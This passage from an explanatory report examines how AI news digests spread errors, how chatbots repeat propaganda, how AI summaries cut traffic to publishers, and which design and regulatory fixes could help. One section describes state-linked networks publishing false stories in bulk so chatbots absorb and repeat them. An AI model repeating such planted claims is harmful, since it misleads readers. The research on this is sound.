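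The BBC complained that month, but Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised only to make AI's role clearer. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) reported that the feature had also garbled headlines from Sky News, The New York Times and The Washington Post. Apple began suspending the feature on 16 January, in a test version of its software, according to Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). The BBC could publish a story about the mistake, but it couldn't send a correction specifically to the people who had seen the alert.

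In 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as saying something he had never said. The words were an AI-generated summary of his views, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such mistakes (Tobitt, 2026). Something similar happened to the β amyloid hypothesis, but in this case a paraphrase became a quotation. Anyone who later quoted those words and credited the Times would have been following good practice, though it isn't known whether anyone did.

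In some cases the supposed journalist doesn't exist. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column and became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name.

A chatbot can also attribute a planted claim to a reputable source. In 2026 NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. Someone had made a video imitating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. The path from the video to the chatbot's answer is well documented, though it isn't clear whether the video's makers used AI.

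A case from Armenia is weaker. In March 2026, fake videos made from genuine footage appeared to show the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Fact-checkers at the Armenian news site CivilNet exposed them. Months later, its journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Pashinyan, and 11 of the 24 answers were a confident yes. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes the answers as traces of the same narrative.

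That link is only presumed. The question was much broader than the videos, and a chatbot might say yes because it seems likely that some famous artist has criticised any given prime minister. Claude's main example, System of a Down singer Serj Tankian, isn't one of the musicians CivilNet named in the videos, so the videos don't explain why Claude chose him. CivilNet couldn't find any such criticism by him, so the answer may well have been wrong.

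These cases document only separate steps of a loop in which an AI system makes an error, an outlet publishes it and another AI system cites the outlet. The full loop is possible, because newspapers have printed AI text by accident and chatbots cite newspapers. A chatbot could also cite the OECD's AI-written summary about Claude and the Pravda sites as the work of an international organisation.

### Why corrections miss people

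When an outlet corrects its article, the digests already on readers' phones stay the same.

Whether a digest repeats an error like AP's depends heavily on when it runs. A daily digest that ran in New York at 5 p.m. on 15 November would have gone out three hours after the alert, when the only sign of a problem was other outlets' caution. One that ran at 7 a.m. the next day would have come after AP's warning to newsrooms but before the formal correction. If a daily digest is equally likely to run at any hour, there is about a 42% chance (10 out of 24) that it will run while a ten-hour error is still uncorrected. An hourly digest would certainly run during that time.

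An hourly digest would also run soon after the correction but might not mention it. If a user has asked for the latest news, the system may treat a revised account of yesterday's explosion as an old story. The reader then gets the error without the correction, even though both were available when the system searched.

AP could at least send an advisory to the newsrooms that had received its alert, because it knew who its subscribers were. A news organisation doesn't know which digests have used its article or who read them.

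Copies can also carry an error into later digests. Suppose 40 sites carry an agency story, and only 30 of them update their pages after the agency corrects it. If a digest picks five of the 40 at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one is out of date. There is a 9% chance that at least three are, and a system that goes with the majority will then repeat the error. If the agency deletes its original page without publishing a correction in its place, the system can't detect that the agency no longer stands by the story.

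A formal retraction does not stop an error from spreading. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study as "the most directly relevant" and described it as peer-reviewed, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Researchers also kept citing the study, and 19 of its 94 citations came after the retraction. A chatbot that was trained on those 19 papers, or searched them, would have found what looked like continuing support for the study.

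Criticising an established error doesn't necessarily stop it from spreading either. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that when scholars try to debunk an entrenched myth, others keep citing it approvingly, which counteracts the criticism. Such myths include the theory that people have different learning styles and the belief that opioids for chronic pain carried little risk of addiction.

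Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots had given it false information about fake images and other false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles on them. So publishing a fact-check does not guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

### Claims planted for AI systems to repeat

Most of the errors so far were accidents, but some governments and their supporters also publish false stories in bulk, partly in the hope that chatbots will pick them up. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, an American living in Russia said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", according to a NewsGuard account relayed by The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian opinion site.

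The most widely reported evidence that this works came from NewsGuard in March 2025. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false stories spread by the Pravda network, the group of Russian sites that Claude later cited in the German study. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about a third of their answers.

Later that year, researchers led by Maxim Alyukov replied in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the information was disputed or unverified. The references tended to appear when reliable outlets had barely covered the topic. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

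The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard asked specifically about stories that the network had promoted, so its figure doesn't apply to news questions in general. Alyukov and colleagues ran a small test, and its four chatbots can't represent every product. Propagandists can also benefit from gaps in coverage, and may prefer subjects nobody else has written about. Whether or not anyone intended it, the chatbot repeats the false story because it has found little else.

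More recent evidence supports the explanation based on gaps. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). If so, the loss of a local newspaper could make an area easier to lie about, even if no one publishes more propaganda.

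### Chatbots against search engines

NPR's article also describes the experiment that produced the answer about Le Point. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the questions of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 the researchers asked six chatbots and four search engines all 30 questions.

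About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers debunked the false story. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the claim about the monastery.

To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR used a looser standard and counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots still failed less often, even though this standard was generous to the search engines, since a reader might not have clicked on the one good link.

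AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Overall, they debunked the false stories more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots did, and they failed to challenge them more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of those they answered. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Far more people see search summaries than use chatbots for news.

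Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. The first objection is fair for estimating how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, but it matters less for comparing products that were all asked the same questions.

A more important limit is that NewsGuard had already written a fact-check on every one of these stories. Some had been circulating for months, so other journalists had also had time to investigate. Good evidence against these falsehoods was therefore likely to exist. In the first hours after AP's alert about Poland, a chatbot had no debunking article to find. The experiment shows that chatbots can often use a correction that others have published, but not that they can notice an error first.

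In one answer, ChatGPT did consider where outlets had got their information, not just how many had reported it. When the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A reader who had seen the same number on a dozen sites would have learned that it probably had a single origin.

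Bad sources may also have made some answers worse. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. The sites might have misled it, or the harder questions might have had fewer good sources.

### When AI text becomes training data

Errors can also spread more slowly, through the text that companies use to train new models. An AI system writes an article with a mistake, a website publishes the article, a crawler collects it, and a later model learns from it. That model may repeat the mistake without searching or naming a source. Most of the answers from memory in Bridgman and Owen's audit didn't name one. An error that arrives this way is hard to trace, and correcting the original page doesn't change what the model has already learned.

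Material published in bulk seems to influence models. NPR describes a study in Nature in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control over Chinese-language media, and found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. Good material can enter training data too, and Wack and other researchers have found that training on fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers.

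Models trained on AI text may also lose less common information, including the one report that disagrees with the rest. Suppose there are 100 articles about the ferry fire, of which 90 give 12 injured and ten give nine. A model writes 100 new articles, copying the number in each from a randomly chosen original. The next model does the same using only the new articles, and so on. The share of articles that give nine will drift up or down by chance until one of the two numbers disappears, and later models can't recover it because they learn only from the previous batch. There is a 90% chance that the remaining number will be 12, whichever number is true.

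This kind of drift is slow. In this example, one version would take about 65 generations on average to replace the other. A model that always wrote the most common number would eliminate the other number in a single generation, and new human reporting could bring the eliminated number back at any time.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that language models deteriorated when repeatedly trained on the output of earlier models, losing rare information first. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if the original human text stayed in the training data alongside the AI text. This is closer to what companies do, since they keep their older data. But old text can't supply facts about this year's events, so for those a new model depends on whatever people and machines have published since.

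In a 2025 study led by Dustin Wright, researchers measured the range of information in 27 language models' answers. They asked about 155 topics connected with 12 countries, phrased the request in 200 ways, and counted the distinct claims each model made. Nearly all the models produced a narrower range than a basic web search. Larger models tended to give a narrower range than smaller ones, but newer models gave a wider range than older ones. The researchers didn't test whether AI text in the training data caused the narrower range.

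Letting the models retrieve web pages before answering widened the range of claims, but the increase varied by country. The models' claims about particular countries also matched English-language Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language.

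## What digests do to the supply of original reporting

New reporting can bring back a fact that copying has crowded out, but someone has to pay for it. Suppose the local paper in the ferry town keeps investigating the fire and discovers that the ship had missed two safety inspections. The story costs $6,000, including two weeks of a reporter's time and a lawyer's fee. It gets 200,000 visits, half of them from search engines. At four cents per visit, the paper earns $8,000, for a profit of $2,000.

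If AI summaries cut visits from search by 40%, the paper loses 40,000 visits and its profit falls to $400. A rival's rewrite might cost $50 and break even at 1,250 visits, so it could still be profitable after a drop in traffic that would make the investigation not worth funding. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why losing readers can hurt original reports more than copies.

Next time, the editor may send the reporter to a press conference instead. If enough editors do the same, fewer original reports appear and later digests have fewer to draw on. The evidence is much stronger for some steps in this loop than for others.

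| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An original report costs more than a copy | Strong: other outlets can republish a story within minutes |
| People who see a summary click on fewer links | Strong: a randomised experiment, though it covered all kinds of websites |
| News sites lose visits | Moderate: newspapers' traffic fell after AI Overviews arrived, but Google also changed its rankings |
| Lost visits mean lost income | Likely, but the amount depends on how an outlet makes its money |
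| Lost income means fewer reporters | Strong for the older loss of advertising, weak so far for AI |
| Digests draw on fewer original reports | Not measured |

### Whether summaries replace visits

The best evidence on clicks is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the US who agreed to install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or weren't sure.

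| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search when the Overview was at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search when it was lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search that didn't trigger an Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

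Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38%, or 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later revised figures. The last row is a check on the method. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups behaved almost identically. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, the difference in clicks reversed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

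The loss across all searches was smaller because only about 42% of searches triggered an Overview. People who saw Overviews made 0.52 clicks per search overall, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by those who didn't. Part of that gap may be chance, since it includes searches that the extension didn't change.

People in the AI Mode group made only 0.36 clicks per search, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. But many people in this group quit or found ways around the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

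The experiment covered only desktop computers, and it included all kinds of websites, not just news sites. News sites could lose less, because Google doesn't show Overviews for some breaking stories. Search Engine Journal reports that the losses were concentrated in searches for information, which would probably include background questions about a war or an election.

Pew Research Center found a similar drop in ordinary browsing. Its *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the same browsing records that showed how rarely people click on an Overview's sources. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

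These records can't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because the two kinds of page came from different searches. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types a long factual question may need only a one-sentence answer. But the gap remained in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, where Pew's researchers controlled for the length and form of the search and for differences between people. Agarwal and Sen studied different people from Pew and used different methods, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than either result alone.

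Neither study shows how many visits news sites lost. In Pew's data, 5% of AI summaries linked to a news site, the same share as for standard search results, so most of the missing clicks would have gone to other kinds of sites.

The main evidence on chatbots is self-reported. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The gap is mostly because only 9% of respondents got news from chatbots, so the 4% is about four in ten of them. People may exaggerate how often they check sources, but nothing in the survey suggests that chatbot users are unusually incurious. Those who click through are also more likely than search users to say they do it to verify the news.

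### Google's reply

Reid (2025), who runs Google's search business, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks from Google Search to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". Reid also said that people were searching more and that slightly more of their clicks led to visits where they stayed on the site. Reid criticised outside studies for flawed methods, but the post included no figures of its own.

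A stable total wouldn't rule out losses for newspapers. Reid acknowledged that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, which left some sites with less traffic. The comparison was also with the summer of 2024, after Google had launched Overviews that May. If people search more because of Overviews, the extra searches could make up for some of the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searches over their two weeks, though changes in habit might take longer.

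According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid later said AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, grabs a fact and leaves. Agarwal and Sen tested this in their revised paper. If Reid is right, the extra visits people made when Overviews were hidden should have been unusually short.

About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds whether or not people saw AI Overviews, so the visits lost to Overviews were not unusually short. If half of the extra visits made by the group without Overviews had been that short, that group's share would have been about 30%. The two groups also returned to the search results about equally often and spent similar amounts of time on the sites they visited. Even a short visit can earn a publisher some advertising money, so losing short visits can also reduce its revenue.

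### From lost visits to smaller newsrooms

Traffic to newspapers has fallen, but it's hard to say how much of the fall is due to AI. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) tracked 30 newspaper sites. Before Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, visits from search were steady and direct visits fell slightly. Afterward, both fell. But Google also changed its page rankings in August 2024, and Overviews don't obviously explain why fewer people went directly to newspapers' sites.

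About three-quarters of the newspapers the researchers studied blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks, compared with publishers that didn't block them. The researchers think these papers' names may have appeared less often in chatbots' answers after the block. If so, AI systems had also been bringing them some readers. The estimate was less certain in two of the three sets of traffic data, and it was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

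Zhao and Berman also looked for cuts in hiring and found none. Newspapers didn't reduce their advertisements for editorial jobs more than those for other jobs, and the editorial share rose. But that share can rise even if the number of editorial advertisements falls, and job advertisements don't record layoffs. The researchers also focused mainly on the period before Overviews, so their result can't establish what happened afterwards.

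American newspapers had been shrinking long before then. They employed more than 50,000 people in 2008 and fewer than 34,000 by 2016, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Circulation fell by about 27% between 2003 and 2014, and the number of reporters covering state governments fell by 35%, as Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) note in *Financing dies in darkness?* One cause was Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took income papers had relied on. Its arrival in an area increased a local newspaper's chance of closing by about ten percentage points.

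This history shows that lost income can close newspapers, but it also makes the effect of AI hard to isolate. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 136 US newspaper closures in the year before its 2025 report, up from 130 the previous year. That looks more like the old decline continuing than a sudden collapse, though papers often cut staff for years before they close.

Individual cuts are just as hard to attribute. Business Insider laid off about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive blamed extreme drops in traffic that were outside its control. But the company was also giving up most of its shopping-links business, so we can't tell how many of the job losses were due to AI.

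Wire services have a related problem, because they depend on many subscribers to share the cost of their reporting. In March 2024 Gannett and McClatchy, two of the largest US newspaper groups, said they would stop using AP's journalism. Gannett said it would put the money into its own newsrooms, and it also signed up with Reuters. AP said the departures wouldn't materially affect its revenue. Cost-cutting seems a more likely explanation than AI digests, which few people used for news at the time. Still, a wire service that loses enough subscribers has to find other customers or employ fewer reporters.

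### Which publishers would leave first

If AI systems keep more of the value of publishers' pages, the best publishers may be the first to shut them out. In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. Each publisher has a quality *θ* between 0 and 1, and the search engine keeps a fraction *e* of the value of the publisher's pages by answering readers directly. A publisher that stays open to AI crawlers earns *r*(1 − *e*)*θ*. One that blocks them earns *ωθ* − *κ*, where *ω* is what it can make from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences, and *κ* is the fixed cost of blocking.

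Suppose *r* is 100, *ω* is 60 and *κ* is 20. The best publisher, with a quality of 1, earns 40 if it blocks, so it leaves once the search engine keeps more than 60% of the value. A publisher half as good would earn only 10 by blocking, so it stays until the search engine keeps more than 80%. A content farm with a quality of 0.2 never leaves, because its alternatives wouldn't cover the cost of blocking.

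The publishers that remain also earn less, so they produce less new material. Peyronnet assumes they switch to content that goes out of date faster. If old material loses its value faster than publishers can replace it, the supply open to AI systems shrinks towards zero. If they can keep up, the supply settles at a smaller size, and the damage can be reversed if the search engine lets more value return to publishers.

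The first prediction has some support. Peyronnet cites research showing that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million, though popularity isn't the same as quality. The prediction of collapse comes from the model's assumptions, not from data. Peyronnet assumes that income from search visits pays for new material, but a public broadcaster or a newspaper with many subscribers could keep reporting without it.

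The model also describes what AI systems can reach, not everything reporters find out. A newspaper that blocks crawlers and is funded by subscriptions may produce as many original reports as before, and digests could still get its reporting from other outlets that repeat it.

### Who gets paid by AI companies

Licensing content to AI companies could replace some of the lost income, and the news agencies were among the first to do it. AP licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023 and agreed in January 2025 to supply news to Google's Gemini. Reuters signed a deal with Meta in 2024, and AFP signed one with the French company Mistral in 2025. These agreements give the agencies new customers as some newspapers leave them.

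Large publishers have done well too. The Wall Street Journal reported that a 2024 agreement between its owner, News Corp, and OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Local papers also receive money, as some are partners in Apple's Siri AI. But Canadian publishers still had no comparable deals in March 2026.

Agarwal and Sen argue that small publishers lack the bargaining power to get licences, which could concentrate payment and visibility among already powerful outlets. They don't have data on this. But in Carragher and Carley's data, AI citations are more concentrated than web traffic, so paying publishers by citation would probably favour the biggest outlets more than advertising does.

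If OpenAI had shared $100 million among news outlets in proportion to how often its models cited them in Yang's 2025 data, Reuters would have received $22.8 million. The 687 outlets outside the top 20 would have received an average of about $48,000 each, which might not cover the full cost of one reporter.

Payment by citation could also reward the wrong newsroom. In the Cloverdale Mall case, Toronto Life would have received the money for facts that the Toronto Star had uncovered. A fixed licence fee avoids this problem, but outlets without a licence still get nothing when a digest uses their work. Neither kind of payment guarantees more reporting, because a publisher can spend the money on something else.

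A licence also can't replace everything a publisher gains from visits. Agarwal and Sen point out that visitors may become subscribers, and that publishers learn from visits what their audience wants. A newspaper that swaps readers for licence fees could become heavily dependent on a few AI companies.

### What happens when a local paper closes

The loss of reporting can cost people money even if they never read the newspaper. US cities and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders charge more interest when they think a loan is riskier or know less about the borrower. Gao and colleagues studied whether borrowing became more expensive in the three years after a local newspaper closed, measuring the change in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

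| Bonds or comparison | Extra interest on new bonds after a closure |
|---|---|
| All bonds in the study | 5.5 basis points |
| Bonds repaid from a specific project's income | 10.6 |
| Compared with a neighbouring county of similar population that had its own newspaper | 7.3 |
| Counties with few newspapers | 10.3 |
| Counties with many newspapers | No significant change |

The comparison with neighbouring counties helps rule out the possibility that a weak local economy both closed newspapers and made lenders nervous, because a regional slump would probably have affected those counties too. The researchers also examined closures linked to the spread of Craigslist, which had little to do with county finances. Those closures raised interest on municipal bonds by four to six basis points.

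The paper's summary gives a cost of $650,000 per bond issue, based on an increase of ten basis points on an average issue of $65 million over about ten years. With the average increase of 5.5 basis points, the cost would be about $360,000.

After newspaper closures, local governments also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, and taxes rose by about $85 per person. Governments more often refinanced bonds early, which almost always loses money. Gao and colleagues conclude that governments became less efficient without newspapers monitoring them.

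McGranahan (2018) questioned that conclusion in *Financing Dies in Darkness?*, a reply presented at a conference before the study appeared in a journal. McGranahan, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, liked the Craigslist test but argued that more staff and spending could mean bigger government rather than waste. Spending per person could also have risen because an area's population fell, even if total spending hadn't increased. Newspapers aren't the only watchdogs either, since credit rating agencies also examine local governments. McGranahan asked whether lenders were reacting to riskier borrowers, to the way governments structured their debt or to a lack of information.

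These are good reasons to doubt that the study measured waste. They are less damaging to its main result, because lenders did charge more after closures, whatever their reasons. In the published paper, interest rose significantly only on uninsured bonds, which suggests that lenders were worried about not being repaid.

The result is harder to apply to AI because the data cover 1996 to 2015, and a newspaper that loses some traffic may cut a reporter or two without closing. Websites didn't seem to make up for the lost papers in that period, since the effect was about the same in states with high and low internet use. AI systems can now read a county's published accounts, which might restore some scrutiny but won't reveal what officials have left out.

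Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends the result to the whole country. The campaign group reached its total by applying an increase of 8.6 basis points to areas that lack local news, assuming that they all pay the premium Gao and colleagues estimated from past closures.

The evidence from other measures of scrutiny is less clear. Usher and Kim-Leffingwell found no statistically significant relationship between newspaper employment and prosecutions for public corruption, according to The Journalist's Resource. Prosecutions are hard to interpret, though, because with fewer reporters, officials might commit more crimes but prosecutors might hear about fewer of them, and the two effects could cancel out.

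## What product design and regulation can do

No single remedy fixes every fault in how news gets from reporters to readers. A link to the right newsroom credits it but doesn't prevent misquotation, and a licence fee can pay for reporting but doesn't show readers how many reporters confirmed a claim.

AI companies could make five changes to the digests themselves:

| Fault | Possible change | Main cost | Evidence so far |
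|---|---|---|---|
| The digest links to a retelling | Trace the story and cite the first report | More pages to fetch, and some originals are paywalled | Researchers have traced stories by hand |
| Copies look like confirmation | Group them and show the number of origins | Software misses rewrites | Grouping helped one language model in an experiment |
| Similar pages crowd out the rest | Rank pages for variety | Weaker sources may get in | An old search technique, but it can reward rewriting |
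| An unchecked report looks settled | Label claims that have one source | Clutter and false reassurance | Tests of similar warnings on false headlines |
| Corrections miss readers | Notify the people who received the error | The company must record what each person read | Facebook has tried something similar |

### How software finds copies

The first four changes depend on recognising copies. Software usually does this by breaking articles into short, overlapping runs of words and counting the runs they share. The sentence "The fire injured 12 people, the coastguard said on Monday" contains eight runs of three words, from "the fire injured" to "said on Monday". If a website cuts "on Monday", the two versions share six runs. The overlap score is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs across both versions, which here is 6/8, or 0.75.

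A million articles make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one at a time. In 1997 the computer scientist Andrei Broder published a shortcut. A program assigns each run of words a random-looking number, always the same one for the same run, and keeps only the smallest number from each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their overlap score. The program repeats this with 200 different numberings, which is usually enough to estimate a score of 0.75 to within about 0.06.

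The method fails if a journalist or an AI system rewrites the sentence as "Twelve passengers suffered injuries in the blaze, according to the coastguard". No run of three words matches, so the score is zero. Programs that compare meaning can link the two sentences, but they may also link them to the local paper's interview with the doctor, because independent reporters at the same fire describe the same facts. A setting loose enough to catch every rewrite will merge some independent reports.

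Comparing texts also can't show whether two reporters spoke to the same anonymous source. AP and Fox News each cited an unnamed American official about the missile in Poland. The two newsrooms could have checked whether it was the same person by comparing names, but promises of confidentiality would normally prevent that.

### Citing the first report

Publishers could help by declaring where their stories came from. In 2010 Google introduced a tag called "original-source", which publishers can use to give the address of the first article to report a story. Such tags are only useful if publishers fill them in correctly.

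On 1 September 2026 Reuters reported that the European Commission was asking publishers about Google's AI opt-out. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, republished the story as *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), but the page's code gives the newspaper's own address as the main version. The next day The Next Web published *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026), which credits Reuters in the text and adds some analysis. The page's original-source tag gives The Next Web's own address, probably because the site's software fills it in automatically. A program that relied on these tags would count two original reports and miss Reuters.

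A better program would follow the credits and links in the text, compare publication times and look for the earliest article that contains the claim. This takes extra time and computing, but the company could trace a popular story once and use the result in every reader's digest.

The first report may be behind a paywall, or a later article may have corrected it. So a digest could credit the newsroom that did the reporting and also link to a free or more recent page. In the Cloverdale Mall case, that would have meant naming the Toronto Star and linking to Toronto Life as well.

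### Showing how many origins a claim has

A digest of the ferry fire coverage could read "five outlets, two origins". Software that missed site D's rewrite would count three origins. Naming the origins would be safer than giving only a number: "the coastguard, through a news agency, and a hospital doctor, through the local paper". A reader could then judge whether the two were likely to make the same mistake. In experiments, that kind of explanation also reduced the illusion of consensus.

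The system should also group copies before it writes, which made phi4 much less likely to accept false claims.

Labels for single-source claims are harder to get right. Suppose 70 of 100 claims have one origin, and the software recognises 42 of them. The other 28 carry no label, and neither do the 30 claims with several origins. Nearly half of the unlabelled claims then depend on one report, but readers may take the missing label as a sign that someone has confirmed them. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unmarked ones.

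A label on 42 claims out of 100 would also be easy to ignore. Digests could reserve it for claims that are recent, important and disputed, or that come from an anonymous source. AP's alert about Poland would have qualified as soon as it went out, because it was recent, important and came from an anonymous source.

### Retrieval that rewards variety

Search systems can avoid choosing five versions of the same page. Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed a simple method in 1998, called maximal marginal relevance. After choosing the most relevant page, the system scores each remaining page like this:

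score = *λ* × relevance − (1 − *λ*) × similarity to the closest page already chosen

The weight *λ* runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value puts more emphasis on variety. If the system has already chosen the agency's dispatch about the ferry and *λ* is 0.7, the scores might be:

| Page | Relevance | Similarity to the dispatch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the dispatch | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Local paper's own report | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
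| Rewrite of the dispatch | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

A system that measures similarity by wording favors the local paper over the copy, as intended, but it favors the rewrite over both. This rewards outlets for disguising copied stories. The system needs to measure variety by origin instead, which again requires tracing stories to their sources.

Favoring variety can also make a digest less reliable. The Pravda sites that Claude cited would score well on variety because they differ from mainstream news. A sensible system would first exclude pages that fail a basic standard of reliability, then look for variety among the rest.

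### Sending corrections to the right people

To correct a digest, a company would have to record which pages supported each claim and which readers received it. If a publisher corrected one of those pages, software could check whether the change affected the claim and, if so, notify those readers. News agencies already send correction notices to their customers, and their licences with AI companies could require the companies to act on these notices.

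Facebook set a precedent for contacting people after they have seen an error. In April 2020 it said it would show messages to users who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful false claims about COVID-19 that it had since removed. Some evidence also suggests that correcting people afterwards works. Nadia Brashier and colleagues reported in 2021 that fact-checks shown right after people read a headline reduced their mistakes a week later by about 25%, compared with about 9% when the fact-check came with the headline and 6% when it came before. But those readers got the correction within moments, and a digest's correction might arrive a day later.

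The main drawback is reduced privacy, because the company has to keep a list of what each person has read. Scheduled digests usually stay in a user's chat history anyway, so many products would have to store little extra data. People would also learn to ignore the notices if they got too many, so a misspelled name shouldn't trigger one.

### Fewer sources, chosen in advance

A company can avoid some of these problems by restricting a digest to vetted sources. NewsGuard's chatbot will do this using NewsGuard's own ratings. That should keep out Pravda and partisan sites made to look like local newspapers, but it also narrows what the digest covers. A digest limited to established outlets would probably have missed the Baltimore story about listening devices on buses until the Sun picked it up. It would also have let through AP's false alert about Poland.

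The New York Times is testing a stricter version, in which some visitors who search its site see short summaries made only from Times journalism, as Semafor first reported in August 2026. *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI system drafted and human editors revised, retells Semafor's report. No Times journalist reviews the search summaries before readers see them, which Semafor says is a first for the paper. The Times Guild, the newsroom's union, wants stronger safeguards in its contract because mistakes could damage readers' trust.

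When one publisher produces both the articles and the digest, it is clearly responsible for the summary and can correct both. But a reader gets no independent check on the Times, and the software can still misstate what the paper's reporters wrote.

The EBU's toolkit is instead meant to improve answers whatever sources they use. It describes a good answer to a news question by the same criteria as the EBU's study, such as accuracy, sourcing and context. It also lists the ways answers fail, with real examples such as Perplexity crediting RTBF for agency reports. Developers can use the list to design tests, and teachers can use it to show people what to look for. The toolkit is a specification, so its effect depends on whether companies adopt it. The EBU's study measured the faults but did not test whether the toolkit reduces them.

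### What Britain has required of Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in regulating how a search company uses publishers' work. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on the company. It proposed rules on publishers' content on 28 January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. Most were due to take effect on 3 December. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from its AI search answers.

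The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) has three main parts. Google must let publishers keep their search content out of its AI products, and can't punish them in ordinary results for doing so. It must explain how it uses the content and give publishers data on how people engage with it in AI search. It must also take reasonable steps to credit content clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach it.

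In the attribution rule, "source diversity" is only one of several factors to take into account, alongside the user's experience and "design aesthetics". The rule does not require Google to find the first report or reveal when five links share one origin.

The CMA also dropped or rejected several ideas that would have helped with errors:

| Proposal | Why the CMA didn't require it |
|---|---|
| Google publishes measures of how factual its AI answers are | Only Google would have to disclose them, which could put it at a disadvantage |
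| A dedicated complaints process for wrong credits | It could involve complaints from a material fraction of several billion websites |
| An independent audit at the start | Google's own plans and regular reports should be enough |
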